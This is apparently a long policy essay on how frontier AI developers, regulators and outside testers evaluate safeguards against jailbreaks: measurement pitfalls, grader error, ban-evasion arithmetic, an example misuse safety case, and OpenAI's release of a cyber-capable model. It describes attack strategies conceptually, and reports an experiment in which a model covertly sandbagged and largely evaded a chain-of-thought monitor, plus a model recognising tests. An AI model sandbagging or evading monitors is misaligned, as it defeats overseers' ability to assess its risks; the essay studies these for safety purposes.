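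Whether a company puts its commitments in one document or two can affect what a regulator can enforce. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties, but its plan to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the originals is in a separate document, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Unless the compliance framework sets the same minimum, a regulator might be unable to act if Anthropic fell below it. Google has a single framework, so anything it adds could become enforceable, which may discourage it from adding much.

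The laws also require some reporting to governments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI blog post, Williams and Freund mention quarterly reports on catastrophic risk under SB 53, and think Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the information that these and the European reports call for. Companies write all of these reports themselves, so the reports' value depends partly on whether outsiders have tested the same models.

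### Who tests, and on what terms

Several kinds of outside organizations test frontier models. For its July test, the UK's AI Security Institute had access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the model's cyber classifiers. Private companies such as Irregular test models' cyber abilities under arrangements with the developers. The US government has a voluntary scheme for access to models before release, which Google joined for Argon. METR evaluates models before release and also reviews how companies monitor the models they use internally.

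The terms for outside testers vary a good deal. METR's arrangements are among the best documented. The Code sets separate terms for evaluators before and after release.

| Arrangement | Access | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, before release | Adequate for the evaluation, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Evaluators keep control of their findings, within their duty of confidentiality |
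| Code of Practice, after release | Free access to the most capable public version and its least restricted counterpart | No period set | The developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days |
| METR's review of risks inside four companies | The most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and non-public evidence | A four-week assessment window | Companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control |
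| METR's tests of monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI | Internal monitoring systems | Three weeks each | METR announced that it had found new vulnerabilities at both |

The third row describes METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Both the pilot and the tests in the last row dealt with AI agents that might cause harm inside a company. The two exercises show that competing companies will accept fairly deep access on similar terms, but they provide little evidence about whether a member of the public could jailbreak a chatbot. The outside results on that question come from other tests.

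Three weeks is a short time, and few people did the testing. One METR employee worked on the test at Anthropic, and one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on the test at OpenAI. If two people find a weakness in three weeks, it is real, and a determined attacker could probably find it too. The developer learns much less if they find nothing, because a hostile state can use more people for longer.

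The Code also bars developers from retaliating, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a model after its release or publishing what they find. To be protected, evaluators must follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing confidential user data. Without this protection, a researcher who reported a jailbreak could lose her account for attempting it. The limit on publication delays has an exception for findings whose disclosure would materially increase the risk. A universal jailbreak that still works would likely qualify, so the most serious findings may take the longest to appear.

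### Whether a finding can stop a release

METR, Irregular and the AI Security Institute have no legal power to block a model. They report what they find, and the developer decides whether to release the model. Under the Code, a signatory must explain in its Model Report whether and how the outside evaluators' input affected that decision. It could still release a model against their advice, but it would have to defend the choice to an office that can ask for the model's withdrawal. This gives the evaluators some extra influence in Europe.

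The developers' own frameworks promise less:

- **Google** involves outsiders "as needed", and decides when that is.
- **OpenAI** works with outside testers on its safeguards if a release warrants it and good testers are available.
- **Anthropic** has a third party check each year whether it has followed its main procedures. It also promises an outside review of a Risk Report, but only if the model is "highly capable" and the report is significantly redacted.

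Anthropic's promise is the most specific, but the condition that triggers it is far off. Williams and Freund note that a model counts as highly capable only if it could take over, or enormously speed up, the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields that matter for international security. Anthropic also judges for itself how heavily it has redacted a report. Williams and Freund conclude that the company will be "grading its own homework" in the meantime.

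Anthropic has gone further than it promised. METR reviewed a section of its February 2026 Risk Report and two sections of the August one, on automated research and on misalignment in high-stakes settings. These reviews are welcome, but Anthropic could stop inviting them without breaking its policy, and neither topic includes how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks. By signing the European Code, all three companies have accepted, at least on paper, a stricter duty to use outsiders than they have imposed on themselves.

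Anthropic defends the narrow trigger by arguing that there are no well-established organisations to carry out broader reviews. That was a fair point in February, but it is somewhat weaker now, because METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months for work that includes assessing risks and evaluating monitoring systems. One organisation could hardly review every frontier model, but as Williams and Freund suggest, Anthropic could help others grow by committing to work with them.

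### Independence, confidentiality and security

A developer's own red team usually knows the system better than outside testers do, but the developer wants to launch the product and decides how long the team works and which results to publish. Outside testers have less to gain if the system passes, and they may try things that nobody inside has thought of. In October 2026, METR and Redwood reported that a review of OpenAI's internal safeguards had found several weaknesses and that they had not verified the fixes OpenAI said it had made, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

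OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing a review that could embarrass it, but the missing verification is a practical problem. A patch can stop the attack described in a report but miss a close variant, so someone needs to attack the repaired system again. None of the three developers promises in its framework that the outsiders who found a weakness will get to do this.

Testers may also be less independent if they need a company's permission to test its future models. They may hesitate to publish a harsh report for fear of losing access, even if the company has no right to edit it. Legal duties help, because a developer that must find evaluators for every major release can't easily shut out all the critical ones. But it may still choose the most lenient of those who qualify.

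Developers also have good reasons for caution. The most informative tests use a version with few or no safeguards, and anyone who stole access to it would not need a jailbreak. Attackers also target testers. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and had later systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Losing a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more serious.

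The tests that reached real systems in July add to this concern. OpenAI says it learned of the AI Security Institute's incident on 3 August, six days after the institute detected it. Its review of outside testing, announced the next day, was also to cover how testers notify the company of incidents and handle passwords.

Developers can give testers deep access without handing over the model. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that outsiders need to look inside a model to uncover hidden risks, and they examine technical safeguards for doing so remotely. The Code also allows testers to work on the developer's premises or on hardware the developer supplies. These arrangements cost more than an ordinary account, but they address much of the concern about theft.

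Confidentiality is harder to reconcile with independence, because readers can't judge evidence they aren't allowed to see. METR's public report on the four companies offers a partial solution. METR first wrote a private report for each company, then stated in the public one that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they don't have to take the developer's word that the redacted material is unimportant.

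## How resistance to jailbreaks is measured

Outside testers usually report a percentage for how well a model's safeguards held. That percentage depends on how many tries the attackers had, whether they could change their approach, and who graded the answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested one jailbreak that succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time by one grading method and 2.7 per cent by another.

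### Six measures

| Measure | What it tells a developer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on direct requests | How often the model declines a plainly worded harmful request | Anyone who tries to get around the refusal |
| Attack success rate on a fixed set | How well the safeguards withstand a list of known attacks | New attacks, and old ones that somebody has adapted |
| Success rate of adaptive attackers | How well the safeguards withstand people or programs that learn from each failure | Attackers with more skill or patience than the testers |
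| Expert hours to a first universal jailbreak | How much skilled work it takes to find a reusable approach | The cost to everyone else once the finder shares it |
| Quality of the help obtained | How useful the answers are to somebody planning harm | How much effort they took to get |
| Chance of detection | How often monitoring catches an attacker | Harm done before that, and attackers who return with new accounts |

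A refusal rate is easy to collect but is weak evidence of how well a model resists attackers. A model that refuses a request once may not refuse it every time. Nguyen and colleagues gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open model, without using a jailbreak. When they made each request once, the model answered none. When they repeated each request 100 times in the same words, an automated grader judged that the model had given harmful help with half of them. Some of the responses were incoherent or irrelevant, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the figure can't be applied to current models.

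The number of hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak is more relevant to severe harm, which usually takes many correct answers. But a jailbreak takes far less time to reuse than to find. If a specialist spends 200 hours finding one and then posts it on a forum, the next user may need five minutes to apply it.

### What counts as a success

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published studies report "attack success rate" as the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded, although the name suggests a share of attempts. It also notes that studies differ on how many tries each request gets. As with xAI's limit, repeated tries raise the chance of success. If each independent try succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 60 per cent after 90 tries and 98 per cent after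 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which a new jailbreak method scored 89 per cent and an established one 31 per cent. The new method had 392 tries at each request and the old one had a single try, so the scores couldn't show which was better. In their own experiment, they repeated plain requests to Llama 2 up to 50 times, with no jailbreak, under settings that made its answers vary widely. At least one try succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88 per cent on the same model, though with a different grader.

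*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure, counting a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. A jailbreak that works nine times out of ten will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but it has only a 35 per cent chance of succeeding in all ten. The looser measure, which requires only one success, suits cases where a single answer would do the damage. The stricter one is closer to Anthropic's old standard, which was whether attackers could get dangerous help "consistently".

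### Why a fixed test set flatters the safeguards

A fixed test set is a list of harmful requests, often already combined with known jailbreaks, that testers run unchanged against every model. It is cheap to run and lets a developer compare successive versions of a model. But new models, like new classifiers, tend to do well against old attacks. A fixed set also doesn't test how a model holds up when an attacker responds to a refusal by trying something else, as real attackers do.

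*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that tests against fixed or low-effort attackers make building a robust defence look "deceptively easy". Its adaptive attackers, both people and programs, fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences.

Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the difference for prompt injection, which poses the same problem for testers as jailbreaking. It compared the most successful fixed attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate was 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive attacks on one small model, and 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks on another.

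Fixed tests can also rank two defences in the wrong order, so a developer who relies on them may choose the weaker one. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), one defence beat another on fixed tests of the same model. But when an attacking program trained against each defence, it got through the one that had done better on the fixed tests 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.0 per cent for the other.

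A badly written list of test requests can also make a model look less safe than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published test. They judged that answering would clearly break the developer's policy in one case, might break it in seven, and would be acceptable in two. Another category of the same test included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and helping with that is not a failure of anything a safety framework covers.

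Results from adaptive testing are hard to compare because each round is different. If one red team needs 40 hours to jailbreak a model and another needs 60 to jailbreak its successor, the safeguards may have improved, or the second team may have been slower.

### Who grades the answers

Large tests produce far more answers than people can read, so testers usually use a program to grade them. The crudest programs look for stock refusal phrases and count any answer without one as a successful jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues used this method to get the 96.0 per cent figure in their study. When they read 50 of one model's answers, they found that 31 only returned the request instead of answering it.

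Their stricter grader, which gave 2.7 per cent, was a language model following StrongREJECT, a published set of scoring instructions. A refusal scores zero. Otherwise, the grader rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is, then adds the two ratings, subtracts 2 and divides by 8. Ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.625, and the researchers counted anything above 0.5 as a success. Neither rating measures whether the answer is true, so a false answer can get full marks if it is specific and convincing.

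The lower number is not necessarily the better one. The study also used a trained classifier, which counted no successes for one jailbreak where the StrongREJECT grader counted 56 in 150 cases. For the jailbreak in the first example, the classifier counted 94 and the StrongREJECT grader 4. The researchers had no human labels to settle these differences, and they tested only small open models.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares graders' verdicts with 6,642 human labels. On a sample split equally between harmful and harmless answers, graders did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. One common grader correctly judged 45 per cent of one model's answers to plain requests and 58 per cent of another's. These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because people labelled only answers that an earlier grader had flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that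 are easy to grade. The people were also judging whether the model had complied, and they could mark instructions as harmful even if the instructions would never work.

False alarms matter most when an attack makes many attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, 200 harmless answers will produce at least one false success about 87 per cent of the time. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate relied on many attempts, and it fell to last place when the researchers corrected for false alarms.

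Graders can also miss successful jailbreaks. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), grading by small language models gave a success rate of 1.0 per cent on a set of answers, against a comparison figure of 24.8 per cent. This is the more dangerous error for a developer about to release a model, because the low rate looks like the result of good safeguards.

A grader with a known accuracy can still give misleading results if its error rates differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which attackers beat each of two systems half the time, and a grader correctly judges 80 per cent of the answers from each. The grader reports an attack success rate of 46 per cent for the first system and 60 per cent for the second. For the first system, it catches 76 per cent of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16 per cent of the failed ones as successes. For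 the second, those figures are 90 and 30 per cent.

A developer who knows those error rates can work back to the true 50 per cent in both cases. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) therefore recommends checking a grader against a sample labelled by people. Researchers should then report the grader's precision and recall, which OpenAI also proposes for its monitors. This takes little work compared with the rest of a red-team exercise, so there seems little reason to leave it out.

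### A worked example

If each jailbreak attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A developer could therefore accurately report a 99.5 per cent block rate even though most attackers who made 200 such attempts would succeed.

If each failed attempt has a 10 per cent chance of getting the account banned, then any single attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding and a 9.95 per cent chance of failing and bringing a ban. Otherwise, the attacker can try again. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens has a 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 9.95), or about 4.8 per cent, chance of succeeding before being banned. Monitoring therefore cuts the risk by more than nine tenths, even though the model is no better at refusing.

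If the attacker can open 20 accounts, however, the chance rises back to about 62 per cent. An account lasts for nine or ten attempts on average, so 20 of them allow nearly as many attempts as the attacker had at the start. With three accounts, the chance would be about 14 per cent. The value of a ban therefore depends on how hard it is to open new accounts, which no test of the model can measure.

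*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives a formula for a similar problem, in which many attackers must each break the defences themselves and risk discovery with each attempt. The formula uses the average number of failures before a success, which is 199 in this example. If each failure carries a 10 per cent risk of discovery, an account has less than a one in a billion chance of getting through 199 failures undetected. The real chance of succeeding before being discovered is 4.8 per cent, because a few lucky attackers succeed early. The formula works well when detection is much rarer than success, but with strong monitoring it could make mediocre safeguards look almost perfect.

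All the percentages in the example assume that attempts are independent, with the same chance of success each time. Several things break that assumption:

- **Requests differ.** If the model always answers one request in 200 and never answers the rest, the average is still 0.5 per cent, but repeating a request achieves nothing. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found a milder version of this, with some requests succeeding on nearly every try and a long tail succeeding rarely. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats repeated attempts at one request separately from attempts at a series of unrelated ones.
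- **Attackers learn.** The fiftieth attempt by a competent person should be better than the first.
- **Developers learn too.** A patch after the thirtieth attempt may make the next 170 useless.
- **Accounts have things in common.** If a ban on one account leads staff to the other 19, the attacker is nearly back to 4.8 per cent. A jailbreak that works on one account will probably work on all of them.

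The first and third make the 63 per cent too high, while the second makes it too low. Account links lower the 62 per cent, and sharing makes each success more valuable. The example still helps show which number matters most, but its output doesn't belong in a safety case.

### What it means to find nothing

A red team that finds no universal jailbreak in *N* hours can say, with roughly 95 per cent confidence, that the average rate of success is below 3/*N* an hour. This assumes that successes come at a steady average rate of λ an hour. The chance of seeing none in *N* hours is then e^(−λN), which falls to 5 per cent when λN is about 3.

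If testers spend 300 hours without a success, the upper bound on their success rate is one per 100 hours. If users as able as the testers together spent 10,000 hours on the model after its release, up to about 100 successes would be consistent with that result.

Some ways of calculating uncertainty hide this. The bootstrap, a common technique, draws new samples from a test's existing results. If every result is a failure, every new sample contains only failures, and it gives a range from zero to zero. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, the exact upper bound for a test with no successes was 3.6 per cent.

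The 3/*N* rule also assumes that all hours of testing are equivalent. Thirty testers who work for ten hours each will never find a jailbreak that takes one person 40 hours to develop, but the rule gives the same bound for their work as for 300 hours by a single tester. It also assumes that the grader was right that no attempt succeeded. Most importantly, the bound applies only to attackers like the testers. A null result from contractors who know little biology may be good evidence that other amateurs would fail, but it is very weak evidence that a virologist would, and no evidence about someone whose method the testers had never heard of.

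### The UK institute's principles

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, set out how a developer can get from such measurements to a justified conclusion. The process has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve, preferably with the attackers in mind and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help out of the system, some keep dangerous users out altogether, and some keep the others effective over time.
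3. Collect evidence that they work, and have third parties either gather some of it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. The institute sees value in outside review and in publishing the justification, with redactions if necessary.

Most of the developers' frameworks don't specify what kind of attacker their safeguards should withstand, and the first step would fix that. It would also make the last step harder to fudge, because the developer would already have committed to a requirement.

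In the institute's own, less helpful example of a requirement, safeguards "must prevent users from being able to" carry out malicious cyber attacks with the model. No finite test can establish that, as the 3/*N* rule shows, and a single jailbreak would refute it. A requirement that testers can check has to specify how much effort the safeguards must withstand and from whom, or how much risk is acceptable. Under the principles, results on existing datasets also count as evidence, and there is no pass mark for any type of evidence. A developer could therefore follow all five steps and rely mostly on a fixed test set, though an outside reviewer ought to object.

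### The example safety case

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, replace the absolute requirement with a limit on expected harm. Several of them work at the institute, and their paper applies the institute's five steps to an imaginary developer whose model would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer therefore can't make what Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls an inability safety case, which argues that a model lacks the necessary capability, and has to base its argument on the safeguards.

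The attackers have little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. Experts write a set of requests that such an attacker would need answered to cause large-scale harm. The developer hides the set from the staff who build the safeguards, so they can't tune their work to the test.

Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered, in any order and wording. They can use whatever a novice could, including jailbreaks posted online. A grader marks each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model would be without safeguards. This is a better measure than whether an answer sounds convincing, because it compares the answer with what the attacker wants. Google's severity grades for jailbreaks may serve a similar purpose. Each red-teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests they got answered after a given amount of time.

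The developer pays the testers for succeeding, gives them no shares in the company, and drops those who do much worse than their colleagues. These measures matter because the results look the same when testers are unmotivated as when the safeguards are excellent.

Bans are tested separately from the main exercise, in which testers keep their accounts but receive a time penalty whenever the system would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and this determines the size of the penalty. This handles the problem of the 20 accounts by converting each ban into a number of hours.

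The developer also adjusts the test to account for patching. A tester who found a universal jailbreak could use it on the entire set of requests in an afternoon. A real novice would have to do other work between answers, and by the next day the jailbreak might no longer work. In the paper's example, the developer patches every 24 hours in normal use, but in the test it also patches after every three successful requests.

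### From hours to risk

An "uplift model" then converts the extra time into expected harm. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can use two a day, so the project would take 30 days with an unsafeguarded model. Suppose also that the red team's results imply that evading the safeguards adds 60 days. If half of all novices would persist for 30 days but only one in twenty for 90, the safeguards cut the number who get all 60 answers by 90%.

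Clymer and colleagues do this with whole curves. For *a* attempts a year, each causing damage *D* if it succeeds, the yearly risk is

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep going. The safeguards change only *p*(*t*). A novice with a given number of answers has the same chance of success as before, but reaches that point later, by however long the evasion took. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded model, subtracts the risk in a world without the model, and compares the difference with a threshold chosen in advance.

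In the safety case, the developer also promises not to deploy a model whose risk is above the threshold, to keep the red team working for as long as the model is available, and to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, the researchers simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards. With their example numbers, risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to carry out their projects.

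A major strength of this method is that developers can quickly recalculate the risk when they get a new result, such as a bug bounty finding a jailbreak that halves the evasion time. A framework that only requires a judgment of whether safeguards are adequate provides no way to do this. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the paper as one path among several, and Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

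### The weakest assumptions

The paper lists six assumptions behind the uplift model, "some of which are false", and argues that a developer can make all of them conservative. That is plainly right for some, such as the assumption that a novice aims to get a fixed number of requests answered each day. If the developer sets that number at the most a novice could use, the risk estimate will err on the high side.

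It is much less convincing for the assumption that a fixed number of people attempt the harm each year. A model that makes a project look feasible could lead some people to start who otherwise never would have, and others to persist for longer. The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't change the rate of attempts. The developer can choose a high number to be safe, but can't tell from the red-team results how high it should be.

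The other inputs have the same weakness. Experts have to estimate how many attempts there will be, how much damage a success would do, how long people persist, and how likely a novice is to succeed with and without the model. Since the formula multiplies attempts by damage, a tenfold error in either produces a tenfold error in the estimated risk. The red team measures evasion time fairly well, but evasion time is only one term in the calculation. Clymer and colleagues recognise that choosing a pessimistic value for every term would make the estimates "cry wolf" and burden developers for no reason.

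Treating the attempts as independent can still give the right expected harm, even if one jailbreak helps everybody at once, because averages add up whether or not the events are connected. But the average doesn't show that several quiet years may be followed by a month in which many attempts succeed.

The method also assumes that a novice needs at least two weeks to cause harm, which gives the developer time to notice and respond. Clymer and colleagues say the case is hard to make when a few requests could do significant damage, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question. This excludes many cyber attacks, although cyber attacks are one of the main risks the frameworks cover.

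The safety case depends on the premise that the model behaves in tests as it will in use, which has become harder to support since May 2025. Part of the support was that language models did not then appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Gemini 4 Argon recognises tests far more often than its predecessors did. A model can recognise a test without cheating in it, and it has no obvious motive to help a novice build a weapon, but a developer who wrote this safety case today would need new evidence for the premise.

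## How test results become a decision to release

The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case calculates a risk and compares it with a limit it chose in advance. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not published such a limit. Their staff collect refusal rates, red-team findings and records of how well the monitors work, and then a senior decision-maker judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

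### What "acceptable" means

Google DeepMind approves a model for release if its safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level". OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Neither company defines these phrases. Google says it combines evidence from testing with "expert-driven estimates of other parameters", which presumably include how many people will attempt an attack.

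The companies also differ on whether a model's benefits can make a risk acceptable. Google balances safety with innovation, and Anthropic has to explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits justify the risk. OpenAI doesn't list benefits among the things its Safety Advisory Group considers. But the group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so the downsides of a delay probably influence it somewhat.

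Two reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree about a release. Suppose both think a model, with its safeguards, adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe attack each year. One weighs this against the benefits to millions of users and approves the release. The other votes against it because if ten models each add the same risk, the chance of at least one attack is about 1 per cent a year. More testing might change their estimate of 1 in 1,000, but they would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

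### The argument for a release

The case for releasing a model with dangerous capabilities has four premises:

1. The model may have a dangerous capability.
2. Its safeguards reduce the chance of misuse by a stated amount.
3. The release is limited, either in who can use the model or in what most users can do with it.
4. The remaining increase in harm is acceptable.

OpenAI made this argument for GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity and began releasing on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report on which OpenAI based its decision.

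### Astra's capability

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level. It allowed internal work on Astra to continue only where that work met stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and paused the rest.

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to designate Astra Critical. Its experts had told the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, and had supervised the work without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to gain full control of the operating system.

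One objection is that OpenAI may have rated the model too high. Irregular, which tested Astra separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When a precautionary rating leads to more safeguards, OpenAI can reasonably reply that it causes only some delay and inconvenience.

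A developer that concludes a model is below a threshold is relying on the model not having deliberately underperformed on the tests. OpenAI rated Astra High rather than Critical for biological and chemical risk because it scored below the Critical level on all four of the tests the company now uses. In a separate experiment, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the model's chain of thought caught less than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate failures, but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. The experiment doesn't show that Astra underperformed on the biology tests, because in the experiment it was told to underperform. Still, the argument for release is somewhat weaker for biology than for cyber attack, where OpenAI had already assumed the worst.

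It is also unclear whether OpenAI's pause complied with the 2025 framework, which required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped only some of the work. It says it held back one large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. The company could argue that it specified the safeguards when it announced the stricter controls on 7 August, but outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI had not written down beforehand what a Critical standard would contain.

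### Layers of safeguards

To support the claim that Astra's safeguards reduce misuse, OpenAI relies on several layers:

- **Refusals.** OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks. For accounts it considers risky, it applies a stricter setting that refuses more.
- **Activation classifiers.** In higher-risk uses, these track patterns inside the model that suggest a harmful answer is coming. They pause the answer while another program checks it.
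- **Misuse monitors.** A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cyber security. A slower model then judges the answers and blocks the dangerous ones.
- **Action against accounts.** OpenAI can restrict, suspend or ban users who keep trying.

Another monitor checks for signs that Astra itself is going beyond what the user asked. This monitor can stop a task, but it runs while Astra works, so some harm may occur before it does.

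OpenAI's best-known figure for Astra, a rise in refusals from 59 to 91.5 per cent, measures only the first layer of safeguards. OpenAI tested the model without its other safeguards, using prompts written by programs it had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models.

| Jailbreak prompts about | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
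| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |

The share of cyber attack prompts that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Astra's refusal rate is 88.4 to 94.4 per cent, so the improvement is much too large to be due to chance.

The comparison is still somewhat unfair to Sol, because OpenAI's programs wrote the prompts to beat earlier models. Sol's very low biology scores show how much this matters, and OpenAI says those scores don't represent Sol's performance in ordinary use. Astra might also have learned to recognise the style of these attacks. OpenAI reduced that problem by taking half the prompts from an attacking program it had not used to train Astra. It also tested Astra against programs that adapt over several turns, and counted Astra as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better than its predecessors on that test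 too, which is more persuasive than a good score on a fixed list of prompts.

### What the remaining 8.5 per cent means

On its own, the model gave unsafe help on 8.5 per cent of the prompts in a deliberately difficult test. This figure doesn't measure the share of attackers who would succeed against the public version, because they would also have to get past the classifiers and monitors.

If those other layers caught 90 per cent of the harmful answers that the model let through, 0.85 per cent of the prompts would succeed. However, a prompt that disguises a harmful request well enough to get past the model may also get past a classifier. If the other layers caught only half of these answers, 4.25 per cent of the prompts would succeed. For biology, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers to make such shared failures less likely. Testers have to attack the whole system to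 find out how often the layers fail together.

OpenAI's automated red team used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100 chips in just one part of testing Astra. Known jailbreaks did not lead to working exploits on a standard benchmark, but the search for new methods found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added countermeasures and said it was continuing to test them. It considers it likely that universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind, so it released Astra without assuming that nobody would find one.

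Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. An attack counted only if it got help that the policy forbids, and OpenAI then checked how much the attack had damaged the model's abilities. Unlike ordinary users, the testers could see which layer had blocked them. This result is probably the best evidence in the system card that the safeguards work together. It would be stronger if OpenAI had stated how many hours the companies spent testing, because readers could then estimate how often similarly skilled attackers might succeed.

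The system card also includes a less reassuring result on biology. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that a version of Astra with safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it thought the model should refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for Sol. Astra also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3 per cent compared with 99 per cent for Sol. SecureBio may want to block some requests that OpenAI's policy allows, and it noted in its earlier test of Sol that some answers are riskier than others when the model doesn't refuse. Even so, the result shows that the 97 and 98 per cent scores on jailbreak prompts don't describe the whole system.

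A single successful jailbreak matters more in cyber attack than in biology, because Astra can do much of the work of a cyber attack by itself. One jailbreak that lasted for a whole task could be enough to carry out an attack. But the browser attack took 41 hours, and a task that long gives the monitors more time to notice it.

OpenAI has set no minimum score on the jailbreak prompts. On 22 September it released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that refused 79.8 per cent of the cyber prompts, well below Astra's score, so OpenAI did not decide to release either model on the basis of its score. The release of GPT-6 Sol is still consistent with the framework, because OpenAI rated the model High rather than Critical.

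### Trusted access as a condition of release

OpenAI released Astra widely but restricted its strongest cyber abilities. A small group of testers got access to these first, and the company planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue, a version of the service for vetted security professionals. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. Each person must also turn on extra account security; otherwise they get the ordinary version.

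Vetted users can do much more than users with ordinary access. On test tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, Astra completed 2.4 per cent with ordinary access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. For authorised attacks on a defender's own systems, the figure rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. OpenAI still blocks many requests from vetted users, and Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of the tasks in a broader test of advanced cyber requests.

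Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's review, reports that Anthropic and Google also put the most cyber-capable versions of their models behind separate access tiers. This seems a sensible compromise, because defenders need to show that a flaw is exploitable before they can persuade anyone to fix it, and most other people don't need help proving this.

The main objection is that the release is less limited than it sounds. Members of the public use the same model as the vetted professionals, with stricter safeguards. A person who jailbreaks the public version may reach some of the abilities that OpenAI meant to reserve for Daybreak Blue. The limit on access would then add little protection beyond the safeguards, and counting it as a separate reason for release would count the same evidence twice.

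OpenAI could avoid this problem by giving the whole model only to vetted users, as it did at first with the advanced cyber features. The risk would then depend on the users, as with Google's Fairwind version. OpenAI's threat model includes stolen accounts and trusted people who exceed their permissions, so it still monitors vetted users.

### Deciding that the rest is acceptable

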